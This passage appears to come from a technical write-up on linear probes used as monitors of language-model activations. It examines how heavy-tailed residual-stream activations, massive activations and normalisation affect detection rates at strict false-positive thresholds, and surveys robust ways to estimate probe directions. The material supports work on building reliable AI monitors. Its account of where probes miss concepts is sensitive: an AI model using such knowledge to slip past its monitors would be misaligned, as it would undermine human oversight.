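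A linear threshold loses far less to heavy tails here than with a shared scale. With ν = 5, it detects 30% where the best rule detects 37%, compared with 11.5% and 36% in the shared-scale example. Summing many independent coordinates averages out their heavy tails, while a shared scale makes every weighted sum heavy-tailed. The kurtosis of single coordinates doesn't distinguish the two cases, because each coordinate has the same distribution in both.

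Averaging also has limits, because very far out, the tail of a sum of Student t variables comes from single extreme coordinates rather than many moderate ones. With 1,000 equally weighted coordinates, single extreme coordinates begin to dominate the linear score's tail at a false-positive rate of roughly 1 in 5,000 for ν = 3, but only at about 1 in 50 million for ν = 5. The damped sum avoids this problem because it caps each coordinate's contribution.

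We could apply the damping function to each coordinate and then train an ordinary linear probe on the results, which would give a curved boundary in the original space. But this damping is optimal only along the axes in which the coordinates are independent, because rotating the axes mixes the coordinates.

### Comparisons with other nonlinear rules

Zabolotnii's 2026 paper tests a discriminant rule for heavy-tailed elliptical classes that may also differ in shape. The log-likelihood ratio for such classes is

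φ(D₁²) − φ(D₀²) + a constant,

where each distance uses its own class's shape and φ is the logarithm of the density as a function of squared distance. For Gaussians φ is a straight line, and the rule reduces to quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), the classical rule for two Gaussians with different covariances. For a Student t, φ(t) is −((ν + d)/2) ln(1 + t/ν), which flattens out at large distances. Zabolotnii proves that in two or more dimensions, for smooth (analytic) densities and leaving aside classes that share a centre and differ only in overall size, a straight-line φ gives the right log-odds only in the Gaussian case.

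The proposed classifier approximates φ with three powers of the squared distance (1/2, 1 and 3/2) and fits their coefficients by logistic regression. The main comparisons are with QDA and a generalised additive model, which learns φ as a flexible smooth curve. On two standard datasets with fairly light tails, the proposed classifier was about as accurate as the additive model, with 97.5% against 97.0% on wine samples and 95.9% against 96.0% on breast-cancer samples. QDA did better on wine, at 99.2%, and about equally well on breast cancer, at 96.4%.

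The heavier-tailed tests used daily returns from six financial series. From five returns, the classifier had to tell whether the volatility of the preceding 21 days was in the top or bottom third. The new rule beat QDA on three series, with 95% confidence intervals for the gain in accuracy of:

- 2.3 to 6.9 percentage points for crude oil, which has an excess kurtosis of 65;
- 3.9 to 12.5 points for the S&P 500, with an excess kurtosis of 17;
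- 0.9 to 4.7 points for the yen–dollar exchange rate, with an excess kurtosis of 9.1.

The new rule tied with QDA on the other three series. Zabolotnii describes the three wins as the three heaviest-tailed series, but the Canadian dollar has a slightly higher kurtosis than the yen (9.3) and showed no clear gain. Improvement therefore tracks tail weight less closely than the paper suggests. The new rule did slightly better than the flexible model on the Canadian dollar and tied with it on the rest.

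None of these tests measures how much a linear probe loses, because both QDA and the new rule are nonlinear. A linear threshold on the returns would be a strange choice anyway, since volatility changes their spread more than their centre. The series weren't elliptical either; a test for skewness rejected that assumption for every series and every class. The results do show that allowing for heavy tails can help a rule that already depends on distances.

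A simulation in the same paper is closer to the question because it varies the difference in shape and the tail weight separately. The background follows a Student t distribution, and the concept moves its centre and multiplies its squared scale by a factor a. With ν = 8 and a = 3, as the training set grew, QDA's error rate levelled off about 1.8 percentage points above the best possible, while the new rule's excess error fell from 2.9 points to 0.05. With a = 3 and a fixed training set, QDA's disadvantage grew from 0.8 points at ν = 12 to 9.4 points at ν = 3. With a = 1, it was close to zero.

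That last result agrees with the theory. When the shapes are equal and QDA has enough data, it converges to the midpoint plane, which makes the fewest errors at equal base rates. But the experiment scores rules only by overall error rate, the measure on which the plane's disadvantage is smallest. Repeating it at a fixed false-positive rate of 1% or 0.1% would be a better test for monitors.

The new rule also needs accurate distances, which are hard to estimate when there are many coordinates. In another simulation, with five times as many coordinates as training examples, its accuracy fell to chance level (50%), while a version that adapted its curve to the data reached 63%. A probe that corrects for heavy tails can therefore do worse than a plain linear one if its corrections depend on a covariance matrix estimated from too few examples.

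## How heavy-tailed residual-stream activations are

A linear threshold loses the most information when background activations have heavy tails and their coordinates become extreme together. Most measurements of real activations come from research on quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits so that it needs less memory and computation. A four-bit format has only sixteen levels, and covering one extreme value can space them so widely that many ordinary values round to zero. Quantization researchers therefore look for extreme numbers anywhere in an activation, but for a probe it matters whether a weighted sum of those numbers is extreme.

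### Four distributions with the same name

Suppose we record a model's activations at one layer in a table, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. "The distribution of activations" could then mean at least four things:

- the pooled distribution of all the numbers in the table;
- the distribution of one coordinate, which is a single column;
- the distribution of scores along a random direction, which is a sum of all the columns with random weights;
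- the distribution of scores along a probe's direction, taken separately for inputs with and without the concept.

Only the fourth shows directly whether a single threshold on the probe score is a good rule, because the score's likelihood ratio compares its distributions in the two classes. The first three can all have heavy tails while the fourth is Gaussian, and the reverse is also possible because the probe's direction is only one among thousands.

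### Pooled distributions

Suppose every coordinate is exactly Gaussian with mean zero, but the variance v differs between coordinates. The fourth moment of a Gaussian is 3v², so the pooled excess kurtosis is

3 · mean(v²)/mean(v)² − 3,

which is above zero whenever the variances differ. If 99% of the coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1% have a standard deviation of 10, it is about 73.5. A linear probe can still be exactly optimal for these activations, and if we divided each coordinate by its own standard deviation, the excess kurtosis would disappear.

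We get the same 73.5 if 1% of the tokens, rather than 1% of the coordinates, have ten times the usual spread. Every coordinate and every probe score is then heavy-tailed. The pooled distribution is identical in the two cases, so we can't tell from it which one we have.

*Learning from Students* (Dotzel, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fitted Student t distributions to the weights and activations of 30 networks, as the basis for a new four-bit number format. Averaged over layers, the fitted degrees of freedom for activations were 6.5 for BERT, 5.9 for OPT-1B, 4.5 for BLOOM-7B, 3.0 for LLaMA2-7B and 1.7 for Mistral-7B. (The paper's rows for BLOOM-560M and Falcon-7B are identical, so at least one is probably a mistake.) If each coordinate separately had 3 degrees of freedom, a linear rule would keep only half of the achievable squared separation. But the fits pool coordinates, so they don't show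 whether each one is heavy-tailed. A Student t variable is a Gaussian multiplied by a random scale, so a pooled distribution can be exactly Student t even when every coordinate is exactly Gaussian, provided the variances differ between coordinates in the right way.

The fits are also weak evidence about the far tails. Dotzel and colleagues compared them with Gaussian fits by the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. The Student t's gap was smaller by 0.018 to 0.117 for the activations of every language model in their main table. But this measure mostly reflects the shape of the bulk, because making one value in 1,000 extreme would change the cumulative distribution by at most 0.001.

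Kurtosis has the opposite weakness, because outliers dominate it. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DartQuant*, took 1,000 activation samples from each of five Llama models and found these values of excess kurtosis:

| Model | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59 |
| Llama 2 70B | 245 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 |

They give one kurtosis value per model and don't say which layer, or which point within a layer, it comes from. Based on their histograms, they model activations as Laplace-distributed "apart from a few outliers". A Laplace distribution has an excess kurtosis of only 3, so those few outliers must account for nearly all of the measured kurtosis.

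A single constant coordinate can make pooled excess kurtosis this high. Llama 2 7B's activations have 4,096 coordinates. If one always equalled 24.5, the others were Gaussian and the overall variance was 1, the pooled excess kurtosis would be about 87. That coordinate would add the same amount to every probe score, so shifting the probe's threshold by that amount would cancel its effect.

Shao and colleagues also report that activations are close to Gaussian after a rotation, which several quantization methods use to spread outliers over all the coordinates. This kind of rotation can remove almost all of the pooled kurtosis, but it doesn't change a probe's scores if we rotate the probe's weights too.

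### Inside and outside the blocks

The measurements also depend on where in the transformer researchers take them. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, a small neural network that processes each token separately. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which each block takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as input, but the stream itself stays unnormalised and its variance grows with depth. A probe on the residual stream therefore receives unnormalised vectors unless the researcher rescales them first.

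*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) plots activations at four points in blocks 8, 16 and 24 of Llama-3-8B, using ordinary web text. The inputs to attention and the MLP looked Gaussian, while the intermediate states inside them looked like Laplace distributions. Since these states feed directly into weight matrices, the Gaussian-looking ones are the normalised copies of the residual stream. The Laplace-like ones are not part of the residual stream, although they affect what the blocks add to it.

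Liu and colleagues don't try to explain the shapes, but they point out that multiplying a Gaussian vector by an independent Gaussian matrix gives a generalised Laplace distribution. For a fixed input vector, the output is Gaussian with a spread proportional to the vector's length. Because inputs vary in length, the overall distribution is a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians, as the Student t is. The weights and activations of a trained model are not independent, so this result only suggests a possible explanation.

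In *Expected Attention*, Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025) found that hidden states in the newer models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B were roughly Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. The queries they plotted also looked Gaussian. Queries are more like probe scores than raw coordinates are, because attention computes them mainly as learned weighted sums of a hidden state's coordinates.

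Both groups judged the shapes by eye, from histograms with fitted curves. A histogram can show that the bulk is close to Gaussian, but it would barely show an excess of extreme values in one token out of 1,000. Devoto and colleagues also tested the Gaussian assumption in practice. Their method estimates the average of exp(q·k/√d), where q is a future query, k is a stored vector and d is the number of coordinates in each. If the queries were strictly heavy-tailed along k, this average would be infinite. The estimates correlated strongly with the actual attention in Llama-3.1-8B over a sequence of 5,000 tokens. Very heavy tails in the bulk of the queries are therefore unlikely, but rare extremes are still possible.

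Outliers also move during training. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan et al., 2026) tracked kurtosis and the largest activations in Qwen3-1.7B, a standard transformer, and GLA-1.3B, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute and omits the usual softmax step. The largest values drifted between coordinates early in training, then settled in a small set of "hot channels", coordinates with persistently large values. Much of the pooled kurtosis in a fully trained model may therefore come from differences between coordinates, which matter less to a probe than differences between tokens.

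Dong and colleagues conclude that GLA has lighter tails, but the evidence is clearer for weights than for activations. Weight kurtosis levelled off near 1.1 in GLA and above 2 in Qwen3, while activation kurtosis was volatile in both. Small blocks of GLA's values also had high kurtosis, even where the kurtosis of the whole set was moderate.

### Massive activations

The largest outliers in language models are called massive activations. They occur in a few coordinates, the same ones for nearly all inputs, and reach thousands of times the median size, mostly on the first token of a text or on delimiters such as full stops. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) summarises earlier findings that these values emerge early in the network, barely change in later layers and act like fixed bias terms. Setting just the largest few to zero makes a model's performance collapse.

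Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations. Some treat them as a by-product of the architecture, since several modifications shrink them with little harm to the model. Others think they stabilise the computation. Vemula tested the first view by splitting the residual stream into a scratchpad and a protected channel that alone determines the output. If massive activations arise because one stream has to serve both functions, they should not appear in the protected channel. They still formed there in models with 160 and 290 million parameters, although they were smaller and more concentrated on the first token. Penalising the model for writing to the protected channel increased this concentration.

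In the same experiment, the unmodified 160-million-parameter model had an excess kurtosis of 81, and its largest coordinate was on average 34 times the size of the median one. In the unmodified models, this coordinate was about as large on the first token as on all the others. The high kurtosis therefore seems to come from a coordinate that is large on every token, rather than only on rare tokens as the usual description of massive activations would suggest. A linear probe can ignore this coordinate to the extent that its value is constant.

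The size of the largest activations varies widely between models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) recorded residual-stream activations at chosen words. The largest absolute value was about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The choice of positions may explain part of the difference. Llama 3 normally places a special marker before the text, and that marker would receive the first-token outlier. Qwen2.5 normally has no such marker, so the outlier can fall on the first word, which may be one of the recorded words.

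If a coordinate is huge on first tokens and ordinary elsewhere, its kurtosis mainly reflects document length. Its excess kurtosis is about 995 for 1,000-token documents, as in the earlier example of a single outlier, but only about 95 for 100-token documents, even though the model processes both in the same way.

First-token outliers are easy to avoid when a probe reads individual tokens, because we know in advance where they are. If a probe instead averages activations over a whole prompt, a value of 8,000 on the first token adds 80 to the average for a 100-token prompt but only 8 for a 1,000-token prompt. The probe's score will therefore depend on prompt length unless the probe gives that coordinate almost no weight. Leaving the first token out of the average removes the problem.

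Extreme inputs reduce the detection rate more when we can't recognise them in advance, especially if they are common compared with the permitted false-positive rate. Suppose a probe score has a standard deviation of 1 and the concept raises it by 4, but for 1% of the inputs in each class the standard deviation is 10. The background again has an excess kurtosis of 73.5. The table gives the detection rates with and without these high-variance inputs.

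| False-positive rate | No wide inputs, single threshold | 1% wide inputs, single threshold | 1% wide inputs, best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 93% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 0.2% | 64% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the wide inputs raise the required threshold only from 2.33 to 2.51. At 0.1%, they raise it from 3.09 to 12.8, far above the scores of nearly all inputs with the concept. The kurtosis is the same in both rows, so we can't judge from it alone whether a linear threshold is adequate. We also need to know how common the extreme inputs are and how low the false-positive rate must be.

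### Why random directions look Gaussian

Let y be one token's activation minus the average over all tokens. For a random direction w of length 1, the score w·y is approximately Gaussian with variance |y|²/d, where d is the number of coordinates. We can generate w by drawing a vector g of d independent standard Gaussian numbers and dividing it by its length. Whatever the coordinates of y are, g·y is exactly Gaussian. In high dimensions the length of g is almost always close to √d, so w·y is approximately g·y/√d.

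A probe scores many tokens along one direction, so this argument, which is about a single token and a random direction, does not directly apply. It extends to many tokens scored along the same random direction if the centred activations of most pairs of tokens are nearly at right angles. The tokens' scores are then nearly independent and look like separate draws, each from a Gaussian with its own variance |y|²/d. If all the centred activations have the same length |y|, the scores follow a single Gaussian.

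If the lengths differ, the result is a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians, and its excess kurtosis is

3 · mean(|y|⁴)/mean(|y|²)² − 3.

This is the same formula as for pooled coordinates, with the squared lengths of the tokens' activation vectors in place of the coordinate variances. If the lengths are log-normal with a typical variation of 30%, the excess kurtosis is about 1.3. If 1% of the vectors are ten times as long as the others, the excess kurtosis is again 73.5, and adding coordinates does not reduce it.

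The argument also fails if a few directions contain most of the variance, because the activations of different tokens are then often far from perpendicular. Li and Subramani found this in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, where very few principal components accounted for 95% of the variance. The number of components needed shrank more gradually with depth in Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2. In a layer dominated by one or two components, the distribution of scores along a random direction mostly takes its shape from the distributions along those components, which may have any shape.

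### Coordinates against random directions

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) compares the tails of individual coordinates with those of random directions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Some directions "die", meaning no input ever activates them. The directions are random at the start of training, so Simon and colleagues could use the distribution of random projections to predict how many would be dead.

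They attribute most of the deaths to an offset, not a heavy tail. In some models, a few coordinates have large, nearly constant values on all tokens. The ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖ measures this offset, where μ and σ are the vectors of coordinate means and standard deviations. γ is below 1 in their GPT-2 example, about 8 in a middle layer of the protein model ESM3 and about 15 in AlphaFold3. A direction that points away from a large μ gets a negative score on every input, so it never activates. Subtracting the mean nearly eliminated these deaths. The same offset only adds a constant, w·μ, to a trained linear probe's score, and a suitable threshold cancels it.

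The Gaussian formula sometimes predicted too many dead directions, which heavy tails could explain. If scores are Gaussian, the largest of 100,000 should be about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. Heavier tails make larger maximum scores more likely, so an occasional input can activate a direction that the formula counts as dead.

ESM3 has both nearly Gaussian and heavy-tailed layers. In layer 8, the excess kurtosis of the coordinates was near zero, and the largest score along one random direction was 4.5 standard deviations. In layer 29, the excess kurtosis was 1.11, and the median largest score across 5,000 random directions was 8.0 standard deviations. A Student t distribution with the same kurtosis has about 9 degrees of freedom and would reach only about 7, so a layer with modest kurtosis can still have a surprisingly long tail.

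The kurtosis of single coordinates also had a correlation of 0.97 with that of random projections. Simon and colleagues therefore use the first as a proxy for the second, since it takes less compute. If the coordinates were independent, adding up many of them would leave almost no excess kurtosis, as in the earlier Laplace example. For random projections to stay heavy-tailed, either many coordinates must become extreme on the same tokens or a few directions must dominate the variance. The first possibility is the shared scale that hurt linear probes most in the Student t examples.

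There is much less evidence for language models. Of the 454 combinations of model and layer in the study, 87 come from language models: GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia and two of ModernBERT. But the detailed comparison of coordinates with random directions covers only ESM3 and another protein model, ESM2-650M. Simon and colleagues report that excess kurtosis is below about 0.3 in most of the 454 combinations, but this doesn't show that it is low in language models, because it could be true even if all 87 of their layers were exceptions.

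### What normalisation removes

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides the results by their standard deviation. Llama and many other models use RMSNorm, which omits the subtraction. Before the model applies learned weights to the coordinates, both methods give every token's vector a length of √d, where d is the number of coordinates. This removes differences in overall length, which are one source of heavy tails and affect all scores at once. It also limits how large scores can be, so their tails can't be heavy in the strict sense. With 4,096 coordinates, no score along a direction of length 1 can exceed 64, though 64 may still be an extreme value.

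Simon and colleagues computed γ with and without normalising each token's activation, which gives indirect evidence of how much activation lengths vary. Unequal lengths inflate σ more than μ, so normalisation raises γ when lengths differ. In the median layer, it raised γ by a factor of 4.3 in ModernBERT-Large and 2.5 in GPT-2, but only 1.1 in ESM3, a protein model. Random projections of the two language models' unnormalised activations may therefore have heavier tails than projections of ESM3's. We can't tell from these ratios whether lengths vary across ordinary text or a few first tokens are responsible. If a few first tokens are responsible, we could drop them.

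ESM3 also shows that equal lengths do not guarantee Gaussian scores. When γ is 8, the constant offset makes up about 98.5% of the average squared length. If one token's fluctuations around the mean were twice as large as usual, its total length would grow by only about 2%. Normalisation would barely shrink these fluctuations, so after subtracting the mean, all the token's scores would be spread twice as widely as usual.

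A massive activation can cause the opposite problem. Suppose one of 1,536 coordinates equals 8,000 and the others are around 1. Normalisation shrinks the large one to about 39 and the others to about 0.005, which almost erases any information they contained. This does little harm on a first token that contains nothing of interest, but it matters on a word the probe is supposed to classify.

Normalising activations to the same length doesn't remove differences in variance between coordinates or in direction between groups of tokens, so the normalised activations can still be far from Gaussian.

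### Activations as a collection of local regions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model the residual stream as many overlapping Gaussian regions instead of one Gaussian with heavy tails. Each region k has a centre μ_k and its own covariance, and the density is a weighted sum:

p(x) = Σ π_k N(x | μ_k, W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ).

Here π_k is the region's weight, the columns of W_k span the main directions of variation within it, and Ψ is a small-scale noise term that all regions share. Shafran and colleagues fitted 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions with ten directions each. They used 100 million activations for each fit, from two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and two of Gemma-2-2B.

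Some regions were narrow, covering for instance the word "in" in different contexts, while others covered broad themes such as films or emotions. Gemma's regions tended to follow particular tokens and Llama's followed topics, and a concept such as emotion usually occupied several neighbouring regions. The regions' centres were often better than a sparse autoencoder's directions for steering what a model writes. This suggests the regions are useful units, but it doesn't test whether activations within each region are Gaussian, and a mixture of Gaussians with enough components can approximate almost any smooth density.

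If the description is roughly right, it offers another explanation for heavy tails along a given direction. Suppose half of the tokens belong to a Gaussian region with a standard deviation of 1 along that direction, and half to a Gaussian region with the same centre and a standard deviation of 3. The combined distribution has an excess kurtosis of 1.9. A rule may be able to infer a token's region from the other coordinates, and could then use a different threshold for each region. Dividing by the squared length similarly adapts a score to how noisy the activation is.

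A linear probe can also fail when tails are light. If a concept occupies two regions with a concept-free region between them, any single plane either misses one of the two or flags the region in the middle, as happened with the earlier concept that shifts a score by +3 or −3. This failure depends on where the regions lie, which kurtosis does not measure.

### Scores within each class

None of these studies reports the distribution of a trained probe's scores separately for inputs with and without the concept. A probe that separates these two classes well can give the combined scores high kurtosis even when neither class is heavy-tailed, so the combined distribution is not enough. Suppose the scores are Gaussian with variance 1 in both classes, and the concept is present in 1% of inputs. If the concept raises the mean score by 5, the combined scores have an excess kurtosis of 3.7, compared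 with 3 for a Laplace distribution. If it raises the mean by 10, the excess kurtosis is 23.5. A single threshold is optimal in both cases, and the probe with the higher kurtosis separates the classes better.

Random directions can't substitute for a probe's direction either, because training selects the probe's direction for how the classes differ along it, and that direction may give most of its weight to a few unusual coordinates. Queries in Llama, Qwen and Gemma look Gaussian, which is somewhat better evidence because the query weights are learned, but those plots combine all kinds of text and can't show rare extremes.

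The missing measurement would be simple to make for an existing probe. It requires the probe's scores on inputs without the concept, taken at the layer and token positions the probe will use in practice. There must be enough of these inputs to reach the part of the tail where the threshold lies. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 100 out of 100,000 would score above the threshold. Scoring inputs with the concept as well, and comparing the two sets of scores, would show whether the likelihood ratio is still rising at the threshold or has begun to fall.

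## Finding the direction and the threshold from heavy-tailed data

A linear probe can also do badly when a good plane exists, because training chose a poor direction or threshold. The direction usually comes from an average over the training examples, so a few extreme activations can rotate it. The threshold can be set using only the order of the scores, in which case extreme values can't distort its false-positive rate.

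### The difference of class means

The simplest method takes the direction to be the mean activation on examples with the concept minus the mean on examples without it. An extreme activation shifts its class mean in proportion to its distance from that mean. With 1,000 examples in each class, one massive activation of 8,000 in a coordinate shifts its class mean in that coordinate by 8. If, by chance, three examples with the concept have such a value and only one without it does, the two means differ by 16.

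Less extreme values add noise in every coordinate. Suppose both classes follow a multivariate Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and 1,000 coordinates, with centres 2 units of scale apart and 1,000 training examples per class. At equal base rates, the midpoint plane makes the fewest errors of any rule, so any extra errors come from training. Each coordinate has a variance of 3, so the noise in the difference between the sample means has a squared length of about 2 × 1,000 × 3/1,000 = 6. The true difference has a squared length of 4, so the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is about √(4/10), or 0.63. The table compares the sample means with other estimates of the centres, assuming the threshold is in the right place.

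| Estimate of the class centres | Cosine with the true direction | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 0.63 | 28.6% |
| Spatial median | 0.79 | 24.3% |
| Mean weighted by 1/τ² | 0.82 | 23.7% |
| True centres | 1 | 19.6% |

The spatial median is the point with the smallest total distance to the examples. Each example has equal influence on it, however far away it is. The weighted mean sets each example's weight using its random scale τ, which we can estimate from the example's length. It is as accurate here as an ordinary mean of Gaussian examples.

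Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, deliberately corrupted the training data for this method. Steering adds the difference of class means to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They used three language models and six behaviours, with 800 training pairs per behaviour. Replacing some examples with random strings of characters shortened the difference but barely changed its direction. Swapping the labels of some pairs also had little effect on the direction but shortened the difference more, as expected, because swapping a share ε of the pairs multiplies the average difference by 1 − 2ε. Only corruption with examples of a different behaviour changed the direction systematically.

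A shorter vector weakens steering but doesn't harm a probe, because we can rescale the threshold. Most of the robust means that Anderson and colleagues tried did little better than the ordinary mean. The exception was Lee and Valiant's, which gives less weight to points far from the centre and usually restored most of the lost length. But the outliers in these experiments were wrong examples rather than correct examples with extreme activations, so we can learn little about heavy tails from them.

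The difference of means also ignores correlations between coordinates. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes activations that overlap considerably along the line between the class means, even though another linear classifier separates them fairly well. Correcting for correlations requires estimating the covariance.

### Fisher's rule with an estimated covariance

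Fisher's rule multiplies the difference of means δ by the inverse of the covariance matrix. An outlier at distance R from its class mean adds about R²/n to the estimated variance in its direction, where n is the number of training examples. If the true covariance is the identity matrix and u is the outlier's direction (with length 1), the estimated weights become roughly

w = δ − [c/(1 + c)](u·δ)u, with c = R²/n.

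If R = 100 and n = 1,000, then c = 10 and the weight along u falls to one eleventh of its proper value. This does little harm if u is unrelated to the concept. The massive activation of 8,000 would add 64,000 to the variance of its coordinate, so Fisher's rule would give that coordinate almost no weight, while the difference of means could depend on it almost entirely.

The number of coordinates is often a bigger problem than outliers. A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than coordinates the estimate has no inverse. *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (Chen and Tang, 2021) cites a proof by Bickel and Levina that Fisher's rule can then be as bad as guessing, even if the data are Gaussian and we use a substitute for the inverse. Ignoring all the correlations between coordinates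 typically works better.

Chen and Tang instead assume that a few directions have large variances and all the others share one small variance. This leaves far fewer parameters to estimate and suits layers in which a few principal components dominate. But their method finds those components from an ordinary covariance matrix, so one activation with a very large norm could create a false component.

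### Logistic regression

Logistic regression fits the weights so that the pulls of all the training examples sum to zero, where an example with activation x, label y (1 or 0) and predicted probability p has pull (y − p)x. An extreme activation on the correct side has almost no pull, because p is almost equal to y. On the wrong side, y − p is close to 1 or −1, so the pull grows with the length of x. At a score of 5, p is 0.993, and a background example pulls about 150 times as hard as a concept example of the same length. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) calls extreme points on the correct side good leverage points and those on the wrong side bad ones, and finds that only the bad ones have a large influence on an ordinary logistic fit.

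A heavy-tailed background produces bad leverage points even when every label is correct. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (Chi and Scott, 2011) explains that these points shrink the weights. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor would leave the direction unchanged, but outliers that are extreme in only one coordinate reduce that coordinate's weight relative to the rest, which changes the direction.

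An L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to zero, can make this worse. Chi and Scott simulated data with one relevant input and 999 irrelevant ones. After they added five and then ten outliers, the relevant input's weight became hard to distinguish from the noise, so the penalty could drop the only useful input.

To remedy this, they minimise the average of (y − p)² instead of the logistic loss. This multiplies each example's pull by a factor proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero at extreme scores on either side. The new loss can have several local minima, so the fit may depend on where it starts. Training also nearly ignores the highest-scoring background examples. These cause the false alarms, so the data used to set the threshold must still include them.

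### Classes with random variance

These arguments cover one outlier at a time. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo, 2023) calculates the combined effect of all the training examples when n and the number of coordinates d are both large and n/d is fixed. Each example is a class centre plus Gaussian noise, with a variance Δ that is drawn at random for each example and shared by all its coordinates, as in the multivariate Student t. The derivation uses the replica method, a physics technique that is not fully rigorous, but its results closely matched simulations with 1,000 coordinates.

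With finite variance and a weak penalty, heavy-tailed classes had lower test error than Gaussian classes with the same means and covariances, for both square loss and logistic loss. The error rate therefore depends on more than means and covariances. A few extreme examples account for much of the heavy-tailed classes' variance, so most examples lie closer to the centre than in the Gaussian case. With 4 degrees of freedom, the average distance from the centre is 89% of the Gaussian figure. But when Adomaityte and colleagues mixed infinite-variance examples into Gaussian classes, the error rose under both losses. Both comparisons concern the overall error rate, so neither shows what happens at a strict threshold.

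Heavy tails also change the best ridge penalty, which adds λ times the squared length of the weights to the training loss. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and, for classes of equal size, their direction approaches the difference of class means. Earlier work found that an infinite λ, and therefore the difference of means, is best for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same variance in every direction. For heavy-tailed classes, Adomaityte and colleagues find that the best λ is finite and depends on n/d.

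Their equations for square loss suggest why. In effect, each training example pulls on the weights in proportion to

(y − s)/(1 + vΔ),

where y is now +1 or −1, s is the score the example would get from a probe trained without it, and v is a positive number that falls to zero as λ grows. With a finite penalty, noisy examples therefore count for less, much as in the weighted mean above. With an infinite penalty this protection disappears. It makes sense to choose λ by testing several values on held-out data, since the best one depends on tail weight and sample size.

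Some penalty is usually necessary. Even with random labels, a plane can separate the training data perfectly until n reaches about 2d, or 8,192 examples for 4,096 coordinates. Below that point, unpenalised logistic regression has no finite solution, and perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the activations contain the concept.

### Classes built from independent factors

*The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2025) studies the opposite case, where there is no shared scale. Each activation is a sum of many fixed directions, each multiplied by its own independent random factor. A few of these factors shift with the concept, and the rest are noise. The theory covers ridge-penalised linear classifiers and again assumes that n and d are large.

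A Gaussian model with the same means and covariances predicts the error rate correctly if the informative factors are Gaussian within each class. The noise factors' distributions don't matter, because the classifier adds up so many of these factors that their sum is nearly Gaussian. If an informative factor is not Gaussian, the prediction is generally wrong.

In that case the choice of loss matters as well. Square loss uses the training data only through means and covariances, so unlike logistic loss, it can't adapt to the shape of a factor's distribution. In one of Mai and Liao's examples, the concept moves one factor to +1.5 or −1.5 and a second to +0.5 or −0.5. The first factor has noise of exactly +1 or −1, so the factor's sign always identifies the class. The second has Gaussian noise of variance 1. With unlimited data, square loss would still weight the factors 3 to 1 and misclassify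 about 1.1% of inputs, while logistic regression would give the second no weight. In simulations with 800 examples and 200 coordinates, logistic loss was more accurate than square loss even when square loss used its best penalty. When Mai and Liao replaced the factors with Gaussian ones, logistic loss lost its advantage.

Logistic loss is therefore the safer default when a probe depends on a few coordinates with unusual distributions. The evidence doesn't cover very heavy tails, because the theory requires finite fourth moments and the synthetic examples have light tails.

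### Robust discriminant analysis

Robust versions of Fisher's rule limit each example's influence on the covariance as well as the means. Feng recommends this for heavy-tailed elliptical classes. A common choice is the spatial-sign covariance, which we compute by subtracting the class's spatial median from each activation, rescaling the result to length 1, and taking the covariance of these unit vectors. Each activation then has the same weight, however far it is from the median.

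Zhuang and Feng compared a rule of this kind with three alternatives, using 200 training examples per class. The table gives the test error rates for data with 100 coordinates, where neighbouring coordinates have a correlation of 0.8.

| Distribution | Spatial-sign rule | Ordinary covariance | Least squares | Rank-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 18.8% | 18.4% | 17.9% | 18.1% |
| Student t, 2 degrees of freedom | 23.7% | 27.0% | 26.3% | 24.6% |
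| Cauchy | 27.4% | 35.1% | 33.9% | 37.8% |

Using the robust rule raises error by up to one percentage point on Gaussian data and lowers it by at least six on Cauchy data. Zhuang and Feng conclude that it outperforms the others throughout, but in their own results for 300 coordinates with pairwise correlations of 0.5, it did worse than least squares on Gaussian data (4.1% against 2.6%) and only slightly better on Cauchy data (16.9% against 17.5%).

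Lu and Feng (2025) tested less extreme tails in *Robust Sparse Precision Matrix Estimation and its Applications*. With 120 coordinates, 200 training examples and a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, robust estimates raised the average of sensitivity and specificity from 68% to 76% for one way of estimating the inverse covariance, and from 75% to 78% for another. On Gaussian data, they lowered it by one or two points. The means and the covariance were both replaced with robust estimates at the same time, so we can't tell from these results which replacement helped more.

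Residual-stream activations may not meet the method's assumptions. The spatial-sign covariance approximates the true shape matrix when there are many coordinates and no direction has a disproportionate share of the variance. In layers where one or two directions dominate, it understates their variance relative to the others. A robust estimate also still needs enough data or a simplifying assumption about the covariance.

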